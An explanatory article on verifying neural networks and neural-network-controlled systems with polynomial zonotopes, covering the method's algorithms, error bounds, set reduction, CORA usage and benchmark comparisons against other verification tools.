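# Polynomial Zonotopes for Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification

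## Verifying neural networks with sets before 2022

Neural network verification means proving that a neural network behaves acceptably for every input in a given range, not just for the inputs that have been tested. One family of methods treats the range of inputs as a set, passes the whole set through the network and checks the resulting set of outputs. How much these methods can prove depends on the shapes they use to represent sets. Most of the usual shapes are convex, meaning that they have no dents, but a network's true set of outputs often has dents. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) therefore used polynomial zonotopes, which can have dents.

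### The two verification problems

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function $\mu$. With weight matrix $W_i$ and bias vector $b_i$ for layer $i$, the network turns an input $x$ into an output by repeating

$$y_0 = x, \qquad y_i = \mu(W_i\,y_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $\mu$ acts on each entry separately. The most common activation function is the ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones by zero. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, is a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(x)$, is a similar curve from −1 to 1. Many networks apply no activation in the last layer. If no layer had one, the whole network would collapse into a single linear map and verification would be easy.

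Open-loop verification checks whether a network's outputs satisfy a property for every input in a given set. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks that could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these networks. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved, among other properties, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead.

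Closed-loop verification checks whether a system controlled by a neural network stays safe, or reaches its goal, from every starting state in a given set. For example, *NNV* (2020), a paper on the verification toolbox of the same name, tests an adaptive cruise control system in which a ReLU network sets the car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the gap between the cars must stay large enough for the next five seconds. *OVERT* (2021) gives the required gap as 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second.

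The network's output now changes the car's speed, the new speed becomes part of the next input, and this cycle repeats 50 times in five seconds. A verifier has to track the reachable set, meaning all the states the system can be in at a given time, and any overestimate in one round carries into the next. The cars' motion makes this harder because it is nonlinear. The equations in JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, a page from another verification toolbox, include a friction term with the square of the speed.

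### Why testing is not enough

Before the ACAS Xu networks existed, engineers had certified such systems partly by running 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues call this insufficient for networks, and the reason is simple: the inputs form a continuum, and any finite number of tests leaves gaps. A network can do almost anything in a gap. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build the function

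$$\tfrac{1}{\delta}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-\delta) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-2\delta)\big],$$

which is zero everywhere except on an interval of width $2\delta$, where it spikes to 1. For any list of test points there is a $\delta$ small enough, and a place $a$, such that every test misses the spike. A test can refute a property, but it can't prove one.

Proving a property requires the image (the exact set of outputs that the network produces from the input set) or at least an enclosure (a set guaranteed to contain the image). If the enclosure contains no forbidden outputs, neither does the image, and the property holds. If it does contain some, they may all lie outside the image, so the verifier must return "unknown" even when the network is safe.

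A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A verifier that uses a single enclosure is sound but not complete. Splitting the input set and enclosing each part separately reduces the excess in the enclosure, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates, but leaves more sets to process.

### The exact image and its price

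For ReLU networks, one could avoid the problem by computing the image exactly. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proves that if the input set is a union of polyhedra, then so is the output of every layer. The algorithm processes each layer one neuron at a time. If a neuron's input is positive across the whole set, the ReLU changes nothing. If it is negative across the whole set, the ReLU sets that coordinate to zero. If the input can have either sign, the algorithm splits the set where the input is zero, leaves the positive half unchanged and sets the coordinate to zero in the other. The next neuron may split each half again, so with $v$ neurons the image can consist of $2^v$ convex pieces.

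For an ACAS Xu network, the exact image can have up to $2^{300}$ pieces in the worst case, or about $10^{90}$. Real cases have far fewer. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, report one ACAS Xu case where the exact image had 421 pieces. But Katz and colleagues prove that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast on all of them. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) still describes exact computation as often infeasible for very large networks.

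### What the cheaper enclosures lose

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to compare the alternatives. Its input $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, and its hidden neurons compute $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its outputs are $h_1-h_2=x$ and $h_1+h_2=|x|$, so the set of possible outputs is a V that runs from (−1, 1) down to (0, 0) and up to (1, 1).

*Intervals* store only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so they cannot record dependences between neurons. Both hidden neurons range over [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts their sum in [0, 2]. The true sum never exceeds 1, because one neuron is always zero when the other is positive.

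*Zonotopes* keep some of the dependence between neurons. A zonotope is a centre $c$ plus a sum of fixed vectors $g_i$, called generators, each scaled by its own factor between −1 and 1. When the input to a ReLU lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the method replaces the ReLU with a sloping line and a band of error around it, which together form a parallelogram. In the example, the line is $0.5x+0.25$ and the error is at most 0.25 either way. The slopes cancel in the second output, which gets its correct range, [0, 1]. The errors still add up, which widens the range of the first output from [−1, 1] to [−1.5, 1.5].

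*Star sets* are like zonotopes whose factors obey arbitrary linear constraints. They can therefore use the triangle relaxation, which requires a neuron's output $y$ to satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

These constraints enclose the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the straight line joining its two ends. On the example, they yield the triangle with corners (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is the smallest convex set that contains the V. Bounding the neurons' inputs requires solving a set of linear programs in every layer.

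That triangle still contains (0, 1), an output the network never produces. No convex enclosure of the whole image can exclude it, since any convex set that contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) also contains their midpoint. If (0, 1) is a forbidden output, a verifier that uses such an enclosure returns "unknown", however much computing time it gets. In larger networks, the relaxation loses further precision because it treats each neuron separately. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds the relaxation overly conservative when applied to every neuron whose input can have either sign, and applies it only to some of them.

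A test by Tran and colleagues on 17 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property shows how often this matters in practice. All 17 are safe, so every "unknown" result means the enclosure was too loose to prove safety.

| Method | Proved safe, of 17 | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 5 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| DeepPoly (a triangle with only two of the three constraints) | 6 | 5.3 to 6.4 |
| Star sets, triangle relaxation | 16 | 5.5 to 13.8 |
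| Star sets, exact | 17 | 6.3 to 1,481 |

The running times are hard to compare fairly because Tran and colleagues reimplemented the zonotope and DeepPoly methods in their own MATLAB toolbox, and ran the exact method on 90 processor cores but the others on one. The counts of verified cases are more informative, and the fastest enclosure failed to verify 12 safe cases.

*Taylor models* can represent non-convex shapes. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the inputs plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. Taylor models suit networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, which are smooth and have Taylor series. The Taylor model method that Kochdumper and colleagues compare against does not handle ReLU. The weakness of Taylor models is that the remainder can grow quickly from one computation to the next.

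Kochdumper and colleagues plotted all these enclosures for randomly generated networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 hidden neurons. Zonotopes and star sets covered the dents in the output set, Taylor models followed them partly, and polynomial zonotopes followed them most closely. They compared the enclosures by eye on deliberately simple networks, without measuring areas, so the plots illustrate the differences but don't establish them conclusively.

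### How polynomial zonotopes arose

Polynomial zonotopes are older than their use on neural networks. Althoff (2013) introduced them in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* to compute reachable sets of nonlinear systems. Earlier methods replaced the nonlinear equations with linear ones plus an error term. When the error became too large, they had to split the set, and the number of sets could grow exponentially with the number of variables causing the error. Althoff used polynomials instead, which approximate the equations more closely. But a polynomial can map a convex set to a non-convex one, and enclosing the result in a convex set would lose the added accuracy, so the method needed a new kind of set that could be non-convex.

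The gains were large on the systems he tried. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system that settles into a loop, polynomial zonotopes followed a complete cycle without splitting. Ordinary zonotopes with the same number of generators grew without limit unless he split them. A Taylor-model tool was about as accurate as polynomial zonotopes but took 46.1 seconds, compared with 23.2. On a nine-variable model of cell ageing, polynomial zonotopes needed no splits and took 1,180 seconds. With ordinary zonotopes, the same polynomial equations took 4,121 seconds and splitting left 6 parallel computations at the end. The older linear method took 18,316 seconds and ended with 98.

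The 2013 format was wasteful, however. It reserved a generator for every possible product of factors up to a chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10 that makes 30,045,015 generators, even if the set needs only one of them. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, a paper that reached its journal in 2021, store only the products that actually occur and list their exponents in a separate matrix. This also removes the need to fix a maximum degree in advance. In the form that the 2022 paper uses, a polynomial zonotope in $n$ dimensions is the set

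$$\left\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{h}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{p}\alpha_k^{E_{(k,i)}}\Big)\,G_{(\cdot,i)} + \sum_{j=1}^{q}\beta_j\,G_{I(\cdot,j)} \;\Big|\; \alpha_k,\beta_j\in[-1,1] \right\}.$$

Here $c$ is the centre. The columns of $G$ are the dependent generators, and column $i$ of the exponent matrix $E$ gives the powers of the factors $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_p$ that scale generator $i$. These factors are called dependent because one of them can scale several generators, which captures how quantities vary together. The columns of $G_I$ are the independent generators, each with its own factor $\beta_j$. They are included for speed. Kochdumper and Althoff note that calculations on independent generators are fast but often over-approximate the result, while those on dependent generators are exact but slow.

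### An example, term by term

The 2022 paper illustrates the definition with a set in the plane:

$$(4,4) \;+\; \alpha_1\,(2,0) \;+\; \alpha_2\,(1,2) \;+\; \alpha_1^3\alpha_2\,(2,2) \;+\; \beta_1\,(1,0).$$

The centre is (4, 4). As $\alpha_1$ runs from −1 to 1, the generator (2, 0) extends this point to a horizontal segment from (2, 4) to (6, 4). Adding the generator (1, 2), scaled by $\alpha_2$, extends the segment to a parallelogram with corners (1, 2), (5, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 6). So far this is an ordinary zonotope.

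The third generator, (2, 2), has no factor of its own. It is scaled by $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$, a product of powers of the first two factors, so its column in the exponent matrix is (3, 1). At the corner (7, 6) both factors are 1, so the new term adds (2, 2) and moves the corner out to (9, 8). At (1, 2) both factors are −1, so the scale is again 1 and the same shift moves that corner to (3, 4), inside the original shape. At the other two corners the factors have opposite signs, so the term subtracts (2, 2) and moves them to (1, 4) and (3, 0), which leaves the set with a dent at (3, 4).

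Finally, the independent generator (1, 0) extends the set by 1 to the left and right. The resulting set is not convex, because it contains (0, 4) and (2, 0) but not their midpoint (1, 2). To enclose it in a zonotope, we give the third generator a new, independent factor. This fills the dent and extends the set's left edge from 0 to −2.

### Why closure under polynomial maps matters

Applying a polynomial to a polynomial zonotope gives another polynomial zonotope. Multiplying two terms multiplies their generators and adds their exponents, so squaring $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$ gives $\alpha_1^6\alpha_2^2$, whose exponents form another column of $E$. Ordinary zonotopes lack this property because they cannot represent the square of a factor. A method that replaces each activation function with a polynomial can therefore pass the set through every layer without having to make it convex. The representation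 grows, however, because squaring a sum of $h$ terms produces $h$ squares and $h(h-1)/2$ cross products.

The V-shaped image shows what this buys. For inputs between −1 and 1, the quadratic $0.25x^2+0.5x+0.25$ lies above the ReLU by at most 0.25. Using it for both hidden neurons gives the enclosure

$$\begin{bmatrix}0\\0.25\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}\alpha_1 + \begin{bmatrix}0\\0.5\end{bmatrix}\alpha_1^2 + \begin{bmatrix}0.125\\0.125\end{bmatrix}\beta_1 + \begin{bmatrix}-0.125\\0.125\end{bmatrix}\beta_2.$$

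When the first output is 0, the second is now at most 0.5. The new set therefore excludes the forbidden point (0, 1), which completes the proof that was impossible with any convex set. However, the new set is not tighter everywhere, since it contains (1, 0.5), which the triangle of the star sets excludes.

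## How the method passes a set through a network

The last example did not explain how its quadratic was chosen, and only one layer needed one. A verifier has to choose a quadratic for every neuron automatically, account for its error, and keep the set small enough to carry through the remaining layers. Kochdumper and colleagues do this one layer at a time in Algorithm 1.

### One layer, step by step

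For each neuron in a layer, Algorithm 1 does the following:

1. It applies the neuron's weights and bias to the current set. This step is exact: the weights multiply the centre and the generators, the bias shifts the centre, and the exponents stay the same.
2. It computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the neuron's input.
3. It chooses a quadratic $g(x)=a_1x^2+a_2x+a_3$ that stays close to the activation function $\mu$ between $l$ and $u$.
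4. It evaluates $g$ on the whole set at once.
5. It computes the approximation error, an interval $[\underline d,\overline d]$ that contains $\mu(x)-g(x)$ for every $x$ between $l$ and $u$, and adds this interval to the result.

The results for the individual neurons become the coordinates of the layer's output set, and each neuron's error becomes an independent generator. If a ReLU's input can't change sign, the algorithm uses $g(x)=x$ or $g(x)=0$, which is exact.

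The V-shaped example shows the steps at work. The input set is $x=\alpha_1$, so the first hidden neuron receives $\alpha_1$, with bounds −1 and 1. The quadratic is $0.25(x+1)^2$ and its error lies in [−0.25, 0], or −0.125 give or take 0.125. The second neuron receives $-\alpha_1$ and gets the same quadratic. Together they give

$$h_1 = 0.125+0.5\alpha_1+0.25\alpha_1^2+0.125\beta_1,\qquad h_2 = 0.125-0.5\alpha_1+0.25\alpha_1^2+0.125\beta_2.$$

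The output layer computes $h_1-h_2$ and $h_1+h_2$, which yields the non-convex enclosure from the end of the previous section. The $\alpha_1^2$ terms cancel in the difference and the $\alpha_1$ terms cancel in the sum, which is possible only because $h_1$ and $h_2$ still share the factor $\alpha_1$.

### Choosing the quadratic

Kochdumper and colleagues offer four ways to choose $g$.

*Polynomial regression* works for every activation function. It takes 10 evenly spaced samples between $l$ and $u$ and picks the coefficients that minimise the average squared distance to the activation function.

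*The closed form* is for ReLUs only. It requires the quadratic to start flat at zero on the left, so $g(l)=0$ and $g'(l)=0$, and to meet the ReLU on the right, so $g(u)=u$. The three coefficients in the paper simplify to

$$g(x)=u\left(\frac{x-l}{u-l}\right)^2.$$

*Taylor expansion* is for sigmoid and tanh. It matches the function's value, slope and curvature at the midpoint of the interval.

*Linear approximation* sets $a_1=0$ and reuses the parallelogram of ordinary zonotopes. For a ReLU whose input can change sign, this means

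$$a_2=\frac{u}{u-l},\quad a_3=\frac{-ul}{2(u-l)},\quad \underline d=\frac{ul}{2(u-l)},\quad \overline d=\frac{-ul}{2(u-l)}.$$

For sigmoid and tanh, $a_2$ is the smaller of the function's slopes at $l$ and $u$, and the error is at most $0.5\,(\mu(u)-\mu(l)-a_2(u-l))$ in either direction. The preprint swaps $\underline d$ and $\overline d$ in both cases, which would make the lower bound positive and the upper bound negative.

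### Bounding the error

For a ReLU, the error bounds are exact and require checking at most five points. The ReLU is 0 to the left of zero and $x$ to the right, so on each side its difference from $g$ is another quadratic. The largest and smallest differences must lie at $l$, 0 or $u$, or where one of the two quadratics has zero slope.

On [−1, 1], the difference is $-0.25(x+1)^2$ left of 0 and $-0.25(x-1)^2$ right of 0. It is 0 at both ends and −0.25 at x = 0, so the error interval has width 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the linear approximation.

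The quadratic can also be less accurate than the line. On [−0.2, 1.8], the closed form is $0.45(x+0.2)^2$. It is 0.018 too high at $x=0$ and about 0.36 too low near $x=0.91$, so its error interval is about 0.37 wide, compared with 0.18 for the line. The ReLU is straight over nine tenths of this interval, and a parabola that has to start flat fits it badly. The formulas imply that the closed form has the larger error whenever $u$ is more than about 4.4 times $|l|$. When $|l|$ is larger than $u$, the closed form has the smaller error, but its advantage over the line shrinks as $|l|$ grows.

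For sigmoid and tanh, the algorithm samples the difference $\mu(x)-g(x)$ at evenly spaced points and bounds how far it can move between them. The slope of the activation function lies between 0 and $\overline\mu$, which is 0.25 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh. The slope of $g$ lies between its values at the two ends of the interval, whose minimum and maximum are $\underline g$ and $\overline g$. The slope of the difference therefore lies between $-\overline g$ and $\overline\mu-\underline g$. With a spacing of

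$$\Delta x\le\frac{\delta}{\max(|\overline g|,\,|\overline\mu-\underline g|)},$$

the difference can change by at most $\delta$ from one sample to the next. (The preprint has $\overline g$ in both terms of the denominator, but its own derivation requires $\underline g$ in the second.) Adding $\delta$ to the largest sampled value and subtracting it from the smallest gives sound bounds, each at most $\delta$ too loose. Kochdumper and colleagues use $\delta=0.001$. For tanh on [−1, 1] with regression, that takes about 1,640 samples.

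Applying these formulas to three cases gives the following widths for the error interval. The regression samples include both ends of the interval.

| Approximation | ReLU on [−1, 1] | ReLU on [−0.2, 1.8] | tanh on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Closed form | 0.25 | 0.37 | n/a |
| Taylor expansion | n/a | n/a | 0.48 |
| Regression | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

In their experiments, Kochdumper and colleagues found that regression usually does better than Taylor expansion for sigmoid and tanh. The last column is consistent with this. A Taylor expansion is very accurate at the midpoint and less accurate towards the ends, while regression spreads the error over the interval. Here the interval is centred on zero, so both methods approximate tanh with a straight line, and regression does better only because it picks a better slope.

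Their finding for ReLUs is harder to explain, because they report that the closed form usually gives a tighter image than regression, yet regression has the smaller error in both ReLU columns. The width of the error interval evidently does not fully predict how tight the final set will be. They also suggest running several methods in parallel and keeping the one with the smallest error, but in both columns that rule would select regression, which they found usually worse for ReLUs. They used regression for the ReLU networks of ACAS Xu.

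### Bounding a neuron's input

All of this depends on the bounds $l$ and $u$. Computing the exact range of a polynomial zonotope means finding the extremes of a polynomial in many variables, which would be infeasible for every neuron. Proposition 1 of the paper gives a bound that is faster to compute by treating each product of factors as independent of the others. A product whose exponents are all even lies between 0 and 1, and any other lies between −1 and 1. The resulting interval is centered at $c+g_1$ and extends by $g_2+g_3+g_4$ to either side.

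Here $g_1$ is half the sum of the dependent generators with only even exponents, and $g_2$ is half the sum of their absolute values. $g_3$ is the sum of the absolute values of the other dependent generators, and $g_4$ is the sum of the absolute values of the independent generators.

The example set from the previous section shows that this bound can be loose. Its first coordinate is $4+2\alpha_1+\alpha_2+2\alpha_1^3\alpha_2+\beta_1$. No term has only even exponents, so the bound is $4 \pm (2+1+2+1)$, or [−2, 10]. The true range is [0, 10]. To reach −2, $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$ would all have to equal −1, but when $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are −1, $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$ is +1. In the second coordinate, $4+2\alpha_2+2\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$, the terms can all reach their minimum or maximum together, so the bound [0, 8] is exact.

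When the bounds on a neuron's input are loose, the algorithm approximates the activation function over inputs that never occur. This usually increases the approximation error, which then loosens the bounds in the next layer.

Bounds computed with Proposition 1 lose some of the benefit of using quadratics. For a single ReLU on [−1, 1], the closed form and the linear approximation both give the output bound [−0.5, 1], although the closed form's polynomial zonotope only extends from −0.25 to 1. The bound is looser than the set because Proposition 1 bounds the $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_1^2$ terms separately. Regression gives [−0.5, 1.07], slightly worse than the closed form despite its smaller approximation error, which may partly explain why the closed form did better in the experiments.

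The quadratic does not improve this interval for a single neuron. Its advantages are the shape of the set and the dependencies that carry over to the next layer. In the V-shaped example, these exclude the forbidden point and narrow the first output's range from [−1.5, 1.5] to [−1.25, 1.25].

### Evaluating the quadratic on a set

Proposition 2 evaluates $g$ on a neuron's input set. The input is a single number, so the set has the form $c+d(\alpha)+z(\beta)$, where $d$ collects the $h$ dependent generators and $z$ the $q$ independent ones. Squaring it produces three kinds of product.

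The square of $d(\alpha)$ gives $h(h+1)/2$ new dependent generators, and this part is exact.

Multiplying $d(\alpha)$ by $z(\beta)$ gives $hq$ products, each containing one $\beta_j$. Each product lies between −1 and 1, so the method replaces it with a new independent factor. The enclosure stays sound but loses the connection between each product and the factors it came from.

Squaring $z(\beta)$ gives $q(q+1)/2$ terms, which also receive new independent factors. Since $\beta_j^2$ can't be negative, the method writes it as $0.5+0.5(2\beta_j^2-1)$, moves the constant into the centre and replaces only the bracket with a new factor, which halves the new generator.

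Turning the independent factors into dependent ones first would keep everything exact, but Kochdumper and colleagues choose the enclosure because it is faster.

The original generators remain as well, since $g$ also has a linear term. One quadratic map therefore changes the counts to

$$h \;\to\; h+\frac{h(h+1)}{2},\qquad\quad q \;\to\; q+hq+\frac{q(q+1)}{2}.$$

A quadratic layer turns ten dependent and ten independent generators into 65 dependent and 165 independent ones. A second quadratic layer would turn those into 2,210 and 24,585. Each layer also adds an independent generator for the error of every neuron it approximates. Without a way to reduce these numbers, the method would be unusable after a few layers.

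### Keeping the set small

The remedy that needs the least computation is to merge duplicates, which are generators with the same product of factors. For example, $\alpha_1 \cdot \alpha_1\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_1^2 \cdot \alpha_2$ are the same product, so their generators can be added together. Kochdumper and Althoff prove that merging leaves the set unchanged, and it takes little more work than sorting the columns of the exponent matrix. The number of generators it removes depends on the set. If the ten dependent generators start with one factor each, the first quadratic map creates no duplicates. After the second, the 2,210 dependent generators have only 1,000 different products, so merging removes more than half of them.

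Order reduction cuts the number of generators further but makes the set larger. Kochdumper and Althoff rank all generators by length and keep the longest. They enclose the rest in an ordinary zonotope, then enclose that in a simpler zonotope with one generator per dimension. In a layer of 50 neurons with a limit of 1,000 generators, this keeps about 950 and replaces the rest with 50. The short generators add little to the set's size, so replacing them usually enlarges the set only slightly at first. But the replacements are independent, so terms that would have cancelled in a later layer no longer can.

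The method can also use linear approximations in some layers. These create no products, so the only new generators are those for the errors. For ACAS Xu, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the rest. They made that choice by hand and left an automatic rule to future work.

Order reduction and the bounds of Proposition 1 share a weakness, because both rely on enclosing a polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one. Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications in Formal Neural Network Verification*, show how bad this can be with a set that has only two generators:

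$$(2,2)+\alpha_1\alpha_2^4\,(1,2)+\alpha_1\alpha_2^2\,(-1,3).$$

The generators nearly cancel in the first coordinate because $\alpha_2^4$ and $\alpha_2^2$ never differ by more than 0.25, so the true range is [1.75, 2.25]. The enclosing zonotope gives each generator its own factor, which widens the range to [0, 4]. Repeated quadratic maps produce many such pairs of similar exponents.

Ladner and Althoff change one exponent to match the other before enclosing the set. In this example, $\alpha_2^4$ becomes $\alpha_2^2$, the two generators merge into (0, 5), and a new independent generator (0.25, 0.5) covers the difference. The bound on the first coordinate is then exact. For larger sets, a greedy algorithm pairs each generator with the one whose exponents can be matched with the least over-approximation. On the output sets of neural networks, the technique gave tighter bounds and tighter order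 reduction. It was developed after the 2022 paper, so that paper's results don't use it.

### What the plotted images can show

Kochdumper and colleagues plotted the output sets of three random networks with 50 hidden neurons, one for each activation function, using the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] as the input set. Polynomial zonotopes followed the dents in these sets most closely. The ReLU plot compares polynomial zonotopes with ordinary zonotopes and star sets, while the other two plots replace star sets with Taylor models.

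The paper gives two reasons for the advantage over Taylor models. First, regression usually fits better than a Taylor expansion, which agrees with the tanh widths above. Second, a Taylor model stores the leftover error as a box. Multiplying a box by a weight matrix generally tilts it, so the result has to be enclosed in a larger box. The independent generators of a polynomial zonotope form a zonotope, which can be multiplied by a matrix exactly.

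However, all three networks had a single hidden layer, so the method squared each set only once and avoided the growth that comes from squaring it again. The plots are good evidence for the quality of one round of approximation, but they don't show how much of the advantage remains after order reduction in a deep network.

### Running the method in CORA

Kochdumper and colleagues built their implementation into CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis from the Technical University of Munich. As Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues explain in *Manual v2026*, a user can build a network layer by layer or import one from a file, for example in the common ONNX format. With a network `nn` loaded, passing a square of inputs through it takes a few lines:

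```matlab
X = polyZonotope([0;0], [1 0; 0 1], [], [1 0; 0 1]);
options.nn.poly_method = 'regression';
options.nn.num_generators = 1000;
Y = nn.evaluate(X, options);
```

`polyZonotope` takes the centre, the dependent generators, the independent generators (none here) and the exponent matrix. The `poly_method` setting selects regression, Taylor expansion (`'taylor'`) or the linear approximation (`'singh'`, named after the first author of the paper that introduced it). CORA applies order reduction when the number of generators exceeds `num_generators`. Raising this limit usually gives a tighter set but increases the running time.

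The type of the input set matters just as much, because `evaluate` also accepts intervals, ordinary zonotopes and Taylor models. The method of the 2022 paper requires a `polyZonotope`. CORA's *Example*, a tutorial on verifying a classifier of handwritten digits, converts the range of possible images to an ordinary zonotope before calling `evaluate`, so copying that line produces a convex enclosure.

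## Networks that steer a system: the closed-loop method and ARCH-COMP, 2022 to 2026

In closed-loop verification, the verifier must enclose the network's outputs and also track how the system moves in response. Kochdumper and colleagues present this as the main application of their method because both the network and the system's motion produce non-convex sets, which polynomial zonotopes can represent.

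### One control cycle

They consider systems of the form $\dot x=f(x,u,w)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the control input and $w$ a disturbance from a known set. The controller is digital: it reads the state every $\Delta t$ seconds and keeps its output constant in between. Algorithm 2 handles each of these cycles in four steps:

1. It passes the current reachable set $\mathcal R(t_i)$ through the network with Algorithm 1, which gives a set $\mathcal Y$ that contains every possible control input.
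2. It combines the two into the Cartesian product $\mathcal R(t_i)\times\mathcal Y$, a set of pairs of states and inputs.
3. It computes where these pairs can go in the next $\Delta t$ seconds. To do this, it treats the input as an extra state that never changes, which gives the extended system
$$\begin{bmatrix}\dot x\\ \dot u\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}f(x,u,w)\\ 0\end{bmatrix}.$$
4. It drops the input coordinates, which leaves a set of states from which the next cycle can start.

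Step 3 produces two sets, one for the end of the cycle and one for the whole interval. The second is necessary because a system can be safe at every control time and still enter an unsafe state in between. The union of the interval sets encloses every state the system can reach up to the final time.

Any reachability algorithm for nonlinear systems could carry out step 3. Kochdumper and colleagues use conservative polynomialization, the method for which Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013. It treats the system's equations much as Algorithm 1 treats an activation function. Over a short time step, it replaces $f$ with a Taylor polynomial and adds an interval that contains the approximation error. The linear part has a known solution, and the method evaluates the higher-order terms on the whole set. In the adaptive cruise control system, for example, the only nonlinear terms are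 squares of speeds, so a second-order polynomial reproduces the equations exactly.

The error depends on where the system can go during the time step, which in turn depends on the error. The method therefore assumes an error interval, computes the resulting set and checks that the actual error fits inside the assumed interval. If it doesn't, the method enlarges the interval and repeats the computation and check.

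### Why states and inputs must share factors

An ordinary Cartesian product pairs every state with every input, including inputs that the controller would never output in that state. Suppose the state is $x=a$ with $a$ between −1 and 1, and the controller outputs $u=-0.5a$. If the system moves at velocity $u$ for one second, the next state is $x+u=0.5a$, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. A verifier that doesn't track the shared dependence on $a$ uses only the ranges [−1, 1] for $x$ and [−0.5, 0.5] for $u$, so its bound on the next state is [−1.5, 1.5].

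The loss compounds with each cycle. The real system halves its distance from zero every second and is within 0.001 of zero after ten seconds. If the verifier loses the link in each cycle, its bound grows by half every second and reaches about 58 after ten seconds, so it fails to verify a controller that works.

Polynomial zonotopes avoid this because Algorithm 1 keeps the factors of its input set. The image therefore depends on the same factors as the states, and step 2 can stack the generators that belong together. Take a controller that outputs $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, again with $x=a$. With the quadratic from the V-shaped example, the combined set is

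$$\begin{bmatrix}x\\u\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0\\-0.125\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}1\\-0.5\end{bmatrix}a+\begin{bmatrix}0\\-0.25\end{bmatrix}a^2+\begin{bmatrix}0\\-0.125\end{bmatrix}\beta.$$

Along the generator $(1,-0.5)$, the input falls as the state rises. The other two generators affect only the input, since they come from the quadratic term and the approximation error. This set gives a bound of [−1, 0.25] on the next state, $x+u$. The true range is [−1, 0], and without the shared factor the bound would be [−2, 1.25].

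Order reduction inside the network can still break part of this link, because the generators it introduces are independent.

JuliaReach represents the system's states with Taylor models but passes them through the network as zonotopes, so it has to convert between the two in every control cycle. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe designed this conversion in 2022 to limit the loss of dependencies. Kochdumper and colleagues, including Schilling, still name that loss as JuliaReach's main bottleneck.

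### The 2022 comparison

Kochdumper and colleagues compared their method with JuliaReach and five other tools on 18 combinations of system and controller. Sherlock and ReachNN\* approximate the whole network with a polynomial, which is often imprecise. Verisig rewrites the network as a dynamical system with an extra state for each neuron, which makes the problem very high-dimensional. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR use Taylor models, whose remainders can grow quickly.

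Polynomial zonotopes verified 17 of the 18 combinations, each in 13 seconds or less. Some of the results follow, in seconds. B1, B2 and B5 are small test systems with two or three state variables, TORA is a spring-mounted cart that a rotating weight has to steady, and Unicycle is a simple model of a car.

| System and controller | Polynomial zonotopes | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, ReLU | 3 | JuliaReach 93, Sherlock 526 |
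| TORA, ReLU | 13 | Sherlock 30, JuliaReach 2,040 |
| Cruise control, ReLU | 2 | JuliaReach 1, Sherlock 4 |
| Cruise control, tanh | 2 | POLAR 312, Verisig 2.0 1,512 |
| B5, sigmoid | 2 | POLAR 25, ReachNN\* 31, Verisig 196, Verisig 2.0 1,063 |
| B1, tanh | 8 | POLAR 25, Verisig 2.0 48 |
| B2, tanh | failed | POLAR 3 |

The polynomial zonotope method failed only on B2 with a tanh controller. Verisig, Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN\* also failed on it, but POLAR, which is based on Taylor models, solved it in 3 seconds. Kochdumper and colleagues give no reason for the failure.

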